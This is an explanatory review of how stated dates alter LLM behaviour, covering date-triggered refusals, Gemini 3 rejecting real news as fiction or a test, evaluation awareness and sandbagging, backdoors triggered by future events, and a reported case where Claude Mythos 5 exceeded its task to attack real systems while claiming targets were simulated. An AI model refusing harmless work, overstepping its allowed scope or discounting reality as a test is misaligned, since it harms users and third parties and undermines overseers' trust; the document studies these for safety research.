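*The Date You Didn't Set*, published in November 2026, counted the items that switched between right and wrong when the date changed (churn), because an average score can hide most of these switches. It tested six open models on four benchmarks, with 96 test items in each, using dates from 2024 to 2026 that such a model might plausibly see. Rerunning a test with the same date and setup reproduced every answer, so any difference came from the date.

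The median churn was 6.6% between two plausible dates and 4.3% between consecutive days, which is about the same as for a change in batch size (4.2%). Average scores changed much less, by a median of 2.3 points between two plausible dates.

Many of a model's answers can switch between right and wrong when the date changes, even if its score moves little, because gains offset losses. Suppose a model answers 64 of 96 coding problems correctly under one date. Under another date, it gets 12 of those wrong but solves 8 that it had previously failed. Twenty answers have switched, so the churn is 20.8%, but the model still solves 60 problems and its score falls by only 4.2 points, from 66.7% to 62.5%. These figures resemble the results for SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model. On the coding benchmark, 20.5% of its answers switched between two dates on average, while its score moved 3.5 points.

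If each of the 20 switches were equally likely to raise or lower the score, the score would move by 3.5 items on average, or 3.7 points. SmolLM3's score moved by 3.5 points, so its switches show little sign of a consistent direction. If all 20 had gone the same way, the score would have moved by 20.8 points. In a test of values, an era effect should move most of the changed answers towards the period's norms.

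The changed answers often came from different reasoning. In one example, the two prompts differed only in whether they gave today's date as 10 or 12 February 2025. Llama 3.2 3B had to find the zeros of *x*² + 1 in arithmetic where 2 counts as 0. It decided that 1² + 1 = 2 is not zero when the date was 10 February, but that it is zero when the date was 12 February.

The length of individual answers also changed between two plausible dates, by an average of 5% in either direction for Mistral Small and 27% for SmolLM3. Increases and decreases could partly cancel out over many tasks, so these figures aren't directly comparable with Lynch's 5% difference between averages. But they show how easily a single task could produce a gap between two months.

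In the two Llama models, the month mattered more than the year. January dates changed Llama 3.2 3B's output probabilities five times as much as its median date did, and December dates about twice as much. This looks a little like a winter break, but the most disruptive dates in these months caused no significant loss of accuracy. The result could be explained either by the Llama prompt, which also states a knowledge cutoff of December 2023, or by the study's choice to measure every change against a date in July, about as far from January as possible. For Mistral Small, by contrast, the year accounted for 83 to 95% of the variation between dates.

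Scores mostly changed little with the date, but GPT-OSS 20B scored 49% on an instruction-following test under one plausible date and 73% under another. The low score came largely from answers that looped and never finished, so it is not a sign of a different attitude to the task.

### Dates that make a model refuse

*The Date You Didn't Set* also searched for the dates that most change a model's output, among about 3.7 million combinations of day, month and year, including impossible ones such as 31 February. Each date was chosen using one set of prompts, and its effect on accuracy was measured on another. Four of the six models lost no significant accuracy. But when the prompt gave the date as 17 January 3846, Llama 3.1 8B's score on MMLU questions fell by 36.5 points from 70.8%. Llama 3.2 3B lost about 20 points on two benchmarks with dates in 1941 and 1963.

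Much of this loss came from refusals. The researchers read all 41 of Llama 3.2 3B's answers that went from right to wrong on these two benchmarks under dates in 1963. The model refused 25 of these harmless tasks, answered 10 incorrectly, and failed 6 because it began with a remark about the date that broke the formatting rules. Most of the refusals were generic, such as "I can't help with that", and only six mentioned the date or the cutoff. The model apparently retained most of its knowledge, since the loss on MMLU under a date in 1941 shrank from 18.8 points to 5.2 when the researchers read the probabilities of the answer letters directly.

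The same dates also increased refusals of harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. Llama 3.2 3B normally refused 6% of these requests, but 22% under the 1941 date and 18% under the 1963 date. Mistral Small's refusals rose from 12% to 24% under the 1941 date, so the tendency isn't confined to Llama. No plausible date had a significant effect on these refusals. Some other safety outcomes also varied with the date.

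Llama's prompt states the December 2023 cutoff directly above the current date, so a date in 1941 contradicts the line before it. The refusals may be a response to this contradiction rather than a sign that a 1941 date itself makes the model more cautious. The researchers tested whether the contradiction mattered by changing the cutoff line for Llama 3.2 3B.

| Cutoff stated in the prompt | Points lost on MMLU, 25 February 1941 | Points lost on following instructions, 28 September 1963 |
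|---|---|---|
| December 2023 (the usual line) | 18.8 | 20.8 |
| 1900 | 0.0 | 5.2 |
| 3000 | 7.3 | 12.5 |
| No cutoff line | 7.3 | 3.1 |

With a cutoff of 1900, the date no longer contradicted the prompt and most of the loss disappeared. But a cutoff of 3000 kept the contradiction and also removed a large part of the loss, so the contradiction can't be the whole explanation. The other four models also had a stated cutoff and a date, and their benchmark losses didn't come from refusals.

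The exact date also mattered, which is hard to explain if the model is responding to the era. Llama 3.1 8B lost 28.1 points on mathematics problems when the prompt gave the date as 1 May 1342, but none when it gave 14 July 1342. With the day fixed at 14 July, no year tested lowered this model's score by more than 5.2 points on mathematics or MMLU. Llama 3.2 3B's results were more regular. On the instruction-following test, it lost between 5 and 21 points across years from 1800 to 1990 and recovered by 2000. Its score therefore depended on a broad period, but the behaviour doesn't match how people acted in that period. For example, people in 1941 didn't refuse to answer questions about anatomy because of the date.

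A test of values can wrongly score a refusal as a moral judgment. Suppose an assistant usually defends interracial marriage but refuses the question when the date is 1941. If the score is the share of answers in favour, it will fall as if the assistant had become more prejudiced. A tester should count refusals separately and repeat the test without the cutoff line. Dates after the cutoff need separate checks, partly because a very late date might lead a model to treat the prompt as a test.

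### Does a stated year change a model's own values?

Nobody appears to have published a direct test, in which an assistant answers the same moral questions in its own voice with many different years stated in the prompt. The two studies of system-prompt dates mostly used tasks with right answers.

The closest evidence comes from *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026), but it varies the real calendar day rather than a stated year. Twice a day for 30 days in September and October 2026, Vasilyev asked five chatbot configurations to score 40 actions of recent American presidents from −5 to +5 for their effect on the long-term flourishing of the American population. A further prompt covered 15 hypothetical reforms. The prompts assigned no role, so the scores are the chatbots' own judgments, though mostly about consequences, because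 Vasilyev asked for the presidential scores to be based on evidence rather than politics.

Two runs on the same day differed by 0.27 to 0.55 points per action, depending on the chatbot. Runs on consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more. Vasilyev attributes most of this increase to the order of the items, which changed every day, because one more day of news could hardly change how a chatbot rates an action taken years ago. Widening the gap from one day to 25 added only another 0.06 to 0.14 points, except for Mistral's chatbot, whose service changed during the month. After 25 days, the other chatbots' scores were still closer to their own earlier scores than to those of another company's chatbot on the same day.

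A month is far too short to reveal an era effect, but the study shows roughly how much noise a test across a longer period would have to overcome. If repeating a question moves its score by a third of a point, a shift of that size between 1870 and 2026 on one question is not evidence of an era effect, but the same shift in the average over 40 questions, in the direction expected for the period, could be strong evidence.

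The study also shows that testing a model on different days doesn't isolate the effect of the date, because other things can change too. On six of the 30 days, Claude Sonnet 5 reported a later knowledge cutoff than usual, and its scores changed on exactly those days. The provider had apparently changed something behind the interface. The chatbots could also search the web, so the news they could find changed from day to day.

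The performance of even a fixed version of a model can vary with the time. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) gave one version of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours for almost three months. Daily and weekly rhythms accounted for about 20% of the variance in its average score, with a swing of 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. Tschisgale and Wulff suspect that providers save computing power at busy times in ways that lower the quality of answers. If so, a model might do worse on Mondays even with no information about what day it is.

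*Dating the Model* reports a small experiment in which GPT-5.1's score on the difficult science test varied by up to 4 points, or about eight questions, over seven real days in December 2025. The two runs on each day gave the same score, so random sampling is an unlikely cause. But the same problem applies here, because the provider's system could have changed along with the date.

A tester can avoid these problems by writing different dates into the prompt and running all the versions within a short time, in random order. But the provider may still add the real date. In a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, a user describes telling several models to behave as though today were 6 February 2026. GPT-5.2 gave that date when asked, but GPT-5 mini gave 12 February. Unless the tester checks which date the model is using, a finding that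 the date has no effect may only mean that the model ignored the one in the prompt.

### Telling an era effect from ordinary sensitivity

Suppose a tester asks an assistant 200 moral questions on which opinion in 1870 differed from opinion today. The prompt first gives the date as 3 March 2026. Changing this to 4 March switches 12 answers, seven towards the norms of 1870 and five away from them. Changing the year to 1870 instead switches 24 answers, 20 of them towards the norms of 1870. The larger number of switches is weak evidence that the assistant is responding to the year itself, because a bigger edit may disturb the model more. The direction of the switches is much stronger evidence, because if each were equally likely to go either way, at least 20 of 24 would go towards 1870 in fewer than one in a thousand tests.

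But irrelevant edits can also shift a model's answers in a consistent direction. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tested models that use a written policy to judge cases as safe or unsafe. Adding irrelevant details to the policy, such as version numbers, changed between 2.5% and 10.5% of each model's 200 verdicts. In all four models, more verdicts changed from safe to unsafe than the other way, and the imbalance was statistically significant in three. For GPT-5.4-mini, 16 of the 21 changes were towards unsafe. The added details apparently made the policy seem stricter.

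An old date could have a similar effect by making a prompt seem more formal, which might make the assistant sterner about everything. To distinguish this from a shift towards the period's values, the tester needs some questions on which the period was stricter than the present and some on which it was more lenient. Respectable opinion in Britain in 1870 was stricter about divorce and working on Sundays, but more lenient about caning and child labour. An assistant that had only become sterner would condemn all four more strongly, while one that had moved towards the norms of 1870 would condemn divorce and Sunday work more strongly and caning and child labour less.

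The result should also hold for dates in general. Lynch's comparison of two months and the refusals on 17 January 3846 both show how misleading a single date can be. The tester should draw several dozen dates at random from each of several periods and treat each date, not each answer, as one observation. If the era affects behaviour, dates in the 1870s should give similar results whatever the day or month. If results differ as much between two dates in the same year as between two dates a century apart, the exact date string probably matters more than the period.

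Another useful check is to write the same date in a different form, because an era effect should survive the change from "1870-03-03" to "the third of March, eighteen seventy". For *Profanity Patterns*, an informal experiment for the security company SplxAI, Schultz (2024) asked GPT-3.5 to repeat a swear word under every date of a year. The graph of how often it complied looked very different when the prompt gave the date in words instead of digits. When the model had to choose a discount for a customer, however, the two forms produced similar patterns over the year. Schultz compared smoothed graphs by eye, so neither result is strong evidence.

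The tester also needs to compare the date with other edits of about the same size. These could include a different user location or a reworded instruction, since both affected scores about as much as the date in *Dating the Model*. For moral questions, *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) offers more demanding comparisons. It keeps the events of a dilemma the same but adds a sentence where the narrator claims to have done nothing wrong or says that friends agree. If a date changes an assistant's verdicts no more than a remark about friends does, the date may still have an era effect, but not an especially strong one.

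For open models, the tester can measure the probability of each answer as well as the answer itself. This could reveal a shift too small to change any visible answer, such as the rise from 0.014% to 0.26% in the example of beating a child for lying. If there is no shift at all, the cue may be too weak. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* found that stating a year often leaves a model's verb tenses anchored in the present.

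## What happens when the implied date is later than the model's training data?

People use an assistant for months or years after its knowledge cutoff, so today's date is usually later than almost everything in its training data. When a prompt is dated 1870, the model can draw on text from 1870, but for a date after the cutoff it has only what people wrote beforehand, such as forecasts, plans, science fiction and the occasional misprinted date. The model can't have learned the norms of that later period, so any era effect would have to come from what it expects those norms to be. It may also treat the date as false.

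### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

In the best-known case, Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and founding member of OpenAI, tried Google's Gemini 3 the day before its release on 18 November 2025. When he told the model that the year was 2025, it answered that this must be a trick. He then showed it news articles and images. According to his account, reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's review *Gemini 3 Pro is a vast intelligence with no spine*, the model argued that the evidence was AI-generated and pointed to tiny details in the thumbnails as proof. Karpathy eventually noticed that the search tool was switched off. Once it was on, the model found the news itself and wrote, "My internal clock was wrong", according to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*.

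BusinessGhana and Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* both attribute the episode to training data that ended in 2024 and the missing internet connection. Karpathy mentioned another possible cause, a stale system prompt in this early version. If that prompt gave an old date, the model had some reason to reject the new one. All of these accounts describe a single conversation, so the wide coverage doesn't show how common the behaviour was.

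At about the same time, Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about AI, asked Gemini 3 to edit a factual article. In the summary of its reasoning that Google shows to users, the model described the article as "a purely fictional scenario" and treated GPT-5, which already existed, as invented. It then returned its edits without mentioning any of this. A stale prompt can't explain the mistake, because the system prompt correctly gave the date as 18 November 2025. Mowshowitz also cites a programmer who saw doubts about the date in a substantial fraction of coding sessions, sometimes even after a web search.

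The behaviour continued into 2026. In February, a user asked Gemini 3 Pro several ordinary questions about current events and read its reasoning. When asked who led the US Department of War, the model answered correctly, but its reasoning described the news reports it had found as a sign of "alternate reality or satire". When asked about the leading language models, it treated GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 as speculation. When asked about the vice president hosting a radio and video show, it treated the question as a test involving hypothetical information, and its reasoning cited the date in the prompt, 12 February 2026, as further evidence of this. Its final answers were nearly always reasonable.

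The pattern is also older than Gemini 3. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, an April 2025 post on Google's developer forum, a user describes how the model noticed 2025 dates while working on a script and blamed the computer's clock. When the user asked about this, the model apologised but then described 3 April 2025 as about a year away.

These observations come from different people using the model in different ways, so they are unlikely to all be flukes. But none of them reported how many conversations they had checked, and people are more likely to publish a strange answer than a normal one. There are no repeated trials to show how often the model gives strange answers.

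Google's *Prompt design strategies*, a guide for developers, recommends two additions to the system prompt of Gemini 3 Flash, another model in the family. One tells the model to follow the provided date when writing search queries, and adds, "Remember it is 2026 this year." The other says that the model's knowledge cutoff is January 2025. Google presumably recommends the reminder because the date alone doesn't always work. Nobody seems to have published a comparable account of later Gemini models, so it's unclear whether they share the problem.

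### Why a model might reject the date

The default year is part of the explanation. A model that receives no date has to get one from its training, and that date is often a year or more behind by the time anyone uses the model. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* includes neutral prompts for finding this default, some of which give a month and a day and leave only the year open, as in "Current month: May. Current day: Sunday. Current year:". The month and day vary so the model can't just complete a familiar date. The same prompts would show which year Gemini assumes before anyone disputes the date with it.

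However, having a default year doesn't explain why a model would keep using it after being told the right one. In the same study, the larger Qwen3.5 models readily stated whatever year their system prompt gave, while most sizes of Gemma 3, Google's family of open models, usually didn't. Google's training methods may be part of the reason, but it was reasonable to doubt most of the years in that test.

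The kind of text that contains such dates helps explain the resistance. In pretraining data that end in January 2025, any document that reports the events of November 2025 as news must be fiction, satire or a forecast, or have the wrong date. A model that has learned this will tend to read real news from that month the same way. To avoid this mistake, it has to learn that people will use it after its training ends. The current date should almost never be earlier than an assistant's cutoff, so the assistant should expect a late date.

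More evidence can make the problem worse. Suppose a model starts with odds of 1 to 99 that someone is feeding it a made-up scenario, and that each surprising headline is five times more likely in a made-up scenario than in the real world as the model knows it. If the model treats the headlines as independent, three of them raise the odds to 125 to 99, a probability of about 56%. Karpathy's articles may have had this effect, since each one was evidence of either a new year or a more elaborate trick. Search results are harder for a user to fake, which would explain why the model changed its answer once it could search. But the doubts in February 2026 persisted even with search results, so a trustworthy source isn't always enough.

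Training models to resist deception could add to the initial suspicion. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or document to take control of an assistant that reads it, often by misleading it about its situation. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes filters and fine-tuning that help protect the model from these attacks. A model that has learned to distrust surprising claims in the text it reads might also distrust a true claim about the date. This is plausible, but there is no direct evidence for it.

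Training on tests is another possible cause. Blair suspects that Google trained Gemini 3 so heavily on tests that it came to treat every situation as one, and that nobody removed this tendency because it raised the model's scores. Test material may also have entered the pretraining data. Test creators often add a canary string, a unique code, to documents about their tests so that developers can exclude those documents from training data. Mowshowitz argues that Google doesn't filter strictly enough for one such string, and cites Dave Orr as saying that Google searches for the contents of the tests instead. That method could remove the questions but leave in articles that describe what tests look like.

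Google's own examination of Gemini 3 Pro lends some support to this explanation. In one training conversation, the model wrote that it strongly suspected the user of checking whether it remembered the first instruction. In another, when the situation seemed contradictory or impossible, its reasoning included "My trust in reality is fading". Many tasks in this kind of training are artificial, so a model that assumes it is being tested will usually be right until real people start using it.

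These causes can operate together, but they should have different effects. If the doubts come mainly from the default year, newer training data should remove them until enough time has passed for them to return. If the cause is a general wariness of deception, the model should reject other surprising claims as readily as dates. If the cause is training on tests, the model should suspect a test even when nothing in the prompt is later than its cutoff. In a casual coding task that required no web search, Blair asked Gemini 3 for the probability that it was being evaluated, and got answers between 10% and 65%. This fits the explanation based on training on tests, although the question may have raised the suspicion, and the prompt may have included the date.

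### How suspicion can change what a model does

A model that mistakes real use for a test may behave more carefully to pass. It may also behave less carefully because it assumes that nobody can get hurt, or follow instructions too literally because it expects an automatic checker. If a high score seems dangerous, it might perform badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. How its behaviour changes therefore depends on what it thinks the test requires.

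One of Google's transcripts shows how literal obedience can arise. The model had to solve problems with a calculator that gave wrong results. It considered correcting them, then wrote in its reasoning that "usually in these environments" one sticks to the tool, because the answers might be checked against the tool's output. That could be sensible in a graded exercise, but an accountant with a broken spreadsheet would want the errors corrected. Google looked for sandbagging in the transcripts and found none, although in several the model clearly recognised that the setting was artificial.

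Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes the most serious example. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, and the usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations.

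In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation to find out why. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated people in the test, but gave invalid reasons for this. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The belief in a simulation may therefore have been partly an excuse, and removing it might not have prevented the attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies. They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated.

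A model can also believe it is being tested because someone told it so. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The instructions said that the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. These cases show why a false belief about being tested matters, but not how a date would produce one. Neither Anthropic nor Järviniemi and colleagues attribute any of the incidents to an implied date.

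Estimates of how common this suspicion is vary widely. In tests for UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) placed hints about a preferred answer in user messages and tool results. Of its 15 models, 11 treated the task as an evaluation in their visible reasoning less than 5% of the time in every condition.

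The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the models and tasks differed and because a model can consider a possibility without acting on it. The 96% also comes from real tests, where the suspicion was correct, so it doesn't measure how often the same model would mistake an ordinary conversation for a test.

Anthropic's own audits measure the effect on behaviour more directly. cheema (2026) explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that an investigator with access to the model's internal states reviewed each transcript, and a judge then scored whether awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice. It had in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic reported almost nothing about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without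 that information, even a precise rate doesn't show whether an audit understates or overstates the risk.

### Is the date itself to blame?

Models appear able to distinguish events before their training cutoff from events after it. Price and colleagues (2024), in *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, found this ability in ordinary models and then used the difference to trigger a planted backdoor. The ability doesn't show that models conclude they are being tested, because a model could recognise an event as unfamiliar without suspecting that it is fabricated.

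The reasoning from February 2026 is the most direct sign of a link, since in it the model cited the date as a reason to think it was being tested. But the prompt was also about an event that would have seemed bizarre to a model whose knowledge ended a year earlier. A model's stated reasons can also be rationalisations, as the invalid ones from Mythos 5 show.

In another case in Google's report, the simulated computer gave Gemini 3 Pro the time as 6 a.m. on 22 November 2024, but an email the model had just sent was stamped 8 a.m. The model wrote that this might be "a simulation artifact" and continued with the task. The cue was the mismatch between the two times, and the date was before the model's training cutoff. If testers set their simulations in 2024, they won't find out how the model reacts to a date it doesn't believe.

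An older experiment came closer to isolating the effect of the date. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) showed newspaper excerpts to text-davinci-002, an early OpenAI model, and asked it whether they were authentic. The model often rejected an excerpt dated after 2022 but accepted the same excerpt with an earlier date, even when the text contained no obvious clue to the year.

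The results were erratic, though. The model might reject an article dated 2050 and accept it again when it was dated 2100. It also accepted a report of snow in New York in July and one about midterm elections in a year that had none, so it wasn't carefully checking whether the date fitted the text. Hubinger and colleagues only weakly believed that the model took text about the future for fiction. They had also removed an earlier example of a future date seeming to improve an answer, because further tests convinced them that "the effect wasn't clearly real". A model that judges an article inauthentic doesn't necessarily suspect that it is being tested.

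A better experiment would vary the date and the strangeness of the content separately. Testers could write one set of prompts about unremarkable events and another about surprising ones, and give each prompt a date before the cutoff, the true current date, and a date several years after that. Among the unremarkable prompts, suspicion should be higher for those dated after the cutoff if the date matters, and the same for all dates if only strange content does.

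The prompts would also need the same format. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) cites work by Devbunova on probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. Probes trained to separate benchmark questions from chats mostly detected the format of the prompt. When the training examples paired each format with both contexts, the probes picked up a genuine signal of being tested. A neatly formatted date line could have the same effect as a benchmark's layout, so the control prompts need an equally neat line about something else.

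The choice of task also matters, because if a model already suspects a test in 96% of cases, a late date can hardly raise the rate, even if it has a large effect on other tasks. If the rate is 5%, testers need about 435 answers per condition for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 10%. Testers should also record what the model does, because an increase in voiced suspicion that changes no decisions would matter far less than a small increase that makes the model ignore the interests of people it believes are simulated.

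### Predicting text from a later year

Hubinger and colleagues were mainly concerned with a different danger, which arises when the model accepts the later date. They wanted to know whether a model that only predicts text could safely help with difficult research. For example, a researcher could ask it for the posts that a forum on AI safety will contain in 2050. The model might then predict text written by the AI systems of 2050, including badly behaved ones.

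The argument has four premises:

1. The model predicts text by modelling the world that produces it, including how text reaches the internet and ends up in a training set. Hubinger and colleagues call this collection process the model's "camera".
2. Given a later date, the model predicts what will really appear then. It doesn't predict what somebody today would write under a false date.
3. By that date, AI systems will write much of the relevant text, especially the most impressive text.
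4. Some of those systems may have harmful aims, and the model considers this likely enough to affect its predictions.

Chess illustrates the third premise. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game almost certainly came from human players, but by 2022 it almost certainly came from a computer. A request for exceptional research could similarly make the model more likely to predict an AI author. The model could imitate a harmful superintelligence without having seen one or being one, based only on the idea that such a system could exist and might want to manipulate its readers. Even a moderately capable imitation could do damage if people trusted it.

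Some invented numbers show how the date enters. Suppose people have a 1% chance of producing a certain research result, while a harmful AI, if one exists, would certainly produce it in order to gain trust. If the model gives such an AI a 0.1% chance of existing today, the probability that it wrote the text is

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 9%

If the prompt implies a year for which the model puts that chance at 10%, the result is

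0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 92%

But a later date also gives people more time. If the extra years raised their chance of writing the requested text from 1% to 20%, the figure would be only 36%. The risk is therefore greatest when the date makes harmful AI more likely without making the text much easier for people to write.

For a base model, the first premise is reasonable, since pretraining optimizes only for prediction. The second is much weaker. Hubinger and colleagues' best guess was that the models of the time mostly predicted text from an alternative present. GPT-3.5 tended to use "today" for the real present even when the prompt asked for text from the future. The Stanford team's finding that stating a year usually didn't change a model's verb tenses is consistent with this.

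Even so, a base model could learn to predict text written later than its earlier training data. Developers often continue training a model on newer data, so a model trained this way might include future documents in what it predicts. If the model instead treats the future date as a sign of fiction, it may still write as a badly behaved AI, because many stories about the future contain one. It would then be predicting human fiction rather than how future machines will behave, but the output could look much the same.

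The first premise is less secure for an assistant. Hubinger and colleagues found it plausible that many fine-tuned models still work as predictors, but were unsure about models trained with human feedback. Post-training usually makes one character far more likely than any other, and a date line would have to overcome that. But an assistant already writes as an AI, so the date would only need to shift the prediction from today's Assistant to a later AI, rather than from a human author to an AI. The model would have to guess the later AI's character.

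Hubinger and colleagues report an early example of a model predicting an AI author. They gave the heading "The future of AI" to text-davinci-002, which wrote a short article and credited it at the end to "an AI writer". When they asked for the author at the start of the article instead, the model gave a human name. The example makes the third premise more plausible, but it doesn't test the effect of a date, because the prompt didn't imply a later one. OpenAI's fine-tuning may also have made the model more likely to describe itself as an AI.

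### Proposed remedies

Some of Hubinger and colleagues' proposals would help a model actually predict the future. Developers could train it on documents in chronological order, so that it always predicts text later than anything it has seen. They could also label every training document with its true date and web address, then ask the model for a document with a later date. Both methods would strengthen the second premise, making the model more useful but also more exposed to the danger. The following proposals aim to reduce that danger.

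| Remedy | How it would help | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only about the near future | Leaves less time for harmful AI to appear | Makes a human breakthrough less likely too |
| Describe a world with slower AI progress, for example after a disaster at chip factories | Makes human authors more likely | Can't rule out that harmful AI already exists |
| Train only on text from before advanced AI | Lowers the starting probability of an AI author | Loses useful data and abilities |
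| Remove AI-written text from the training data | Teaches the model that its sources are human | Some AI text may get through, and AI could influence human writers |
| Describe a world where developers use safer methods | Makes well-behaved AI authors more likely | Requires knowing which methods are safe |
| Split the work into many short, separate requests | Keeps each request plausible for human authors | Many requests give many chances of a bad result |
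| Ask for nothing beyond human ability | Removes the need for an AI explanation | Limits what the model can do |

Splitting the work into more requests raises the chance that at least one of them will draw on a harmful AI. If each request has an independent 1% chance of doing so, the chance across 100 requests is 63%. The risk grows more slowly if the requests are closely related, because the model may then predict human authors for all of them or for none.

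Training on old text resembles the approach behind vintage models such as talkie. A model that has seen nothing after 1930 would have little reason to predict text by a modern AI, beyond what it picked up from leaked later text or from post-training. Giving a modern model an old date is a much weaker version of this approach. The model still knows what happened after that date, so Hubinger and colleagues warn that it might treat an altered past as fiction, or as a sign that a superintelligence had interfered with the record.

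Later experiments have varied future dates without testing the main claim. The Stanford team measured verb tense and *The Date You Didn't Set* measured accuracy and refusals, but neither examined what kind of author the model was predicting. One could test this by giving a base model the same opening dated 2015, 2025 and 2035, then measuring how likely the byline is to name an AI and how often the continuation deceives or manipulates the reader. The test should include openings clearly labelled as fiction, because a rise in AI bylines could otherwise come from the model writing science fiction rather than predicting a real document.

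## Does updating a model's knowledge of the present change its values?

A model given a later date in its prompt learns only that time has passed, whereas a knowledge refresh also gives it information about what happened in that time. Much of this information comes from text that contains opinions as well as facts, and some methods of adding it alter parameters that the model's values depend on. A refresh could therefore change a model's values even if its developers only wanted to update its factual knowledge.

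### Three ways to refresh a model

The most thorough method is continued training, in which a model learns to predict newer documents just as it learned to predict the original ones. This can move associations as well as facts, as when OLMo2's tense year moved forward by two years between stages of pretraining. Developers can update the base model in this way and then repeat the post-training. Grafting avoids the repetition. The developer subtracts the base model's old parameters from its new ones and adds the difference to the existing assistant:

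new assistant = old assistant + (new base model − old base model)

*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) uses grafting to give new beliefs to a model that has already been post-trained. An earlier project used grafting to teach a chat model a new language.

A developer can also target a single belief. In synthetic document fine-tuning, a language model writes many articles, reports and posts that treat a claim as true, and the developer trains the target model on them. Researchers have used this mainly to study how beliefs affect behaviour, but it could also teach a model about a new law.

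Finally, a developer can put new facts in the prompt or let the model search the web. This leaves the parameters unchanged, so it can't erase earlier training, and its effect normally ends with the conversation. But the model may not accept the new information, as when Gemini 3 doubted real news.

### When the law changes and the values don't

Suppose that, after a model's knowledge cutoff, a country bans parents from smacking their children. A parent there asks the model to write a note allowing the babysitter to smack a child for lying. The old version writes the note, but the refreshed version refuses.

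The simplest explanation is that the refreshed version has learned about the ban. If both versions avoid helping people break the law, their values are the same and only their information differs. But the new training text may also have contained many articles condemning smacking, and the model may have learned to condemn it too. Or the model may have inferred that it should imitate a different kind of speaker, for example because newer text contains more conversations in which cautious AI assistants decline such requests. The extra training may also have weakened what the model learned in post-training about what to refuse.

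As in the wine example, a tester can find out how much of the difference between the two versions the ban explains by stating the relevant fact in the prompt. In this invented example, the tester tries 100 wordings of the request. The old version writes the note 80 times and the refreshed version 10 times. The tester then changes the request so that the family lives in an unnamed place, and tells both versions what the law there is.

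| What the prompt says about the law | Old version | Refreshed version, if only its facts changed | Refreshed version, if something else changed too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| Parents may smack their children | 80 | 80 | 45 |
| Parents may not smack their children | 10 | 10 | 6 |

If the refreshed version writes 80 notes when told that smacking is legal, the ban explains the whole of the original 70-point gap. If it writes 45, the ban explains only half.

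More questions can narrow down the cause of the rest of the change. If the refreshed version also refuses more requests unrelated to children, the cause is more likely to be eroded post-training or a different assumed speaker than a new view of smacking. If the change is limited to smacking, the tester can ask both versions for their own opinion of it. The tester has to ask about public opinion separately, because a refresh could update the values a model attributes to people without changing its own.

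### Training on newer text

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) ran an early experiment on whether training on newer text gives a model newer attitudes, described in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*. They continued training two models from 2019, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on news articles and Reddit posts from left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources, grouped into six collections of similar size. They then split each collection at 20 January 2017, the day of Donald Trump's inauguration, and trained separate copies of the models on the text from before and after that date.

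Feng and colleagues measured political leaning with the political compass test, which has 62 statements, such as "Mothers may have careers, but their first duty is to be homemakers." The answers produce an economic score from left to right and a social score from liberal to conservative, each between −10 and 10. RoBERTa predicts missing words, so Feng and colleagues gave it each statement followed by "I ___ with this statement" and compared the total probability of words like "agree" and "support" with that of words like "disagree" and "oppose". GPT-2 wrote a response to each statement, and another model judged whether the response agreed.

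In most cases, the copy trained on the later text ended up further from the political centre than the copy trained on the earlier text. Feng and colleagues interpret this as the models picking up the growing polarisation of American politics. One of the exceptions was RoBERTa, which moved to the left economically when trained on right-wing Reddit posts from after the inauguration. This might reflect anti-establishment feeling among those users.

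The source of the text could matter a great deal. On average, training on social media moved RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points, compared with 0.64 for news. Training on left-wing Reddit posts moved it from 2.97 to −3.03, though most shifts from partisan training were much smaller. Training for longer or on more text did not push the model to the extremes of the scale.

These results show that continued training on ordinary text can change a model's political answers. They are weaker evidence about a normal refresh, because Feng and colleagues trained each copy on text from one political side or from the centre. If left-wing and right-wing text pull a model in opposite directions, a mixture of both could leave its average position unchanged even as society becomes more polarised. Neither model was an assistant, and the test has well-known flaws, including vague statements and a focus on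 Western politics.

In *Evaluating Short-Term Temporal Fluctuations of Social Biases in Social Media Data*, Zhou, Bollegala and Camacho-Collados (2024) tested something closer to a series of real refreshes: versions of RoBERTa updated with new Twitter posts every three months between 2020 and 2022. The tests used pairs of sentences, one expressing a stereotype and the other contradicting it. A score above 50 meant that the model favoured the stereotypes.

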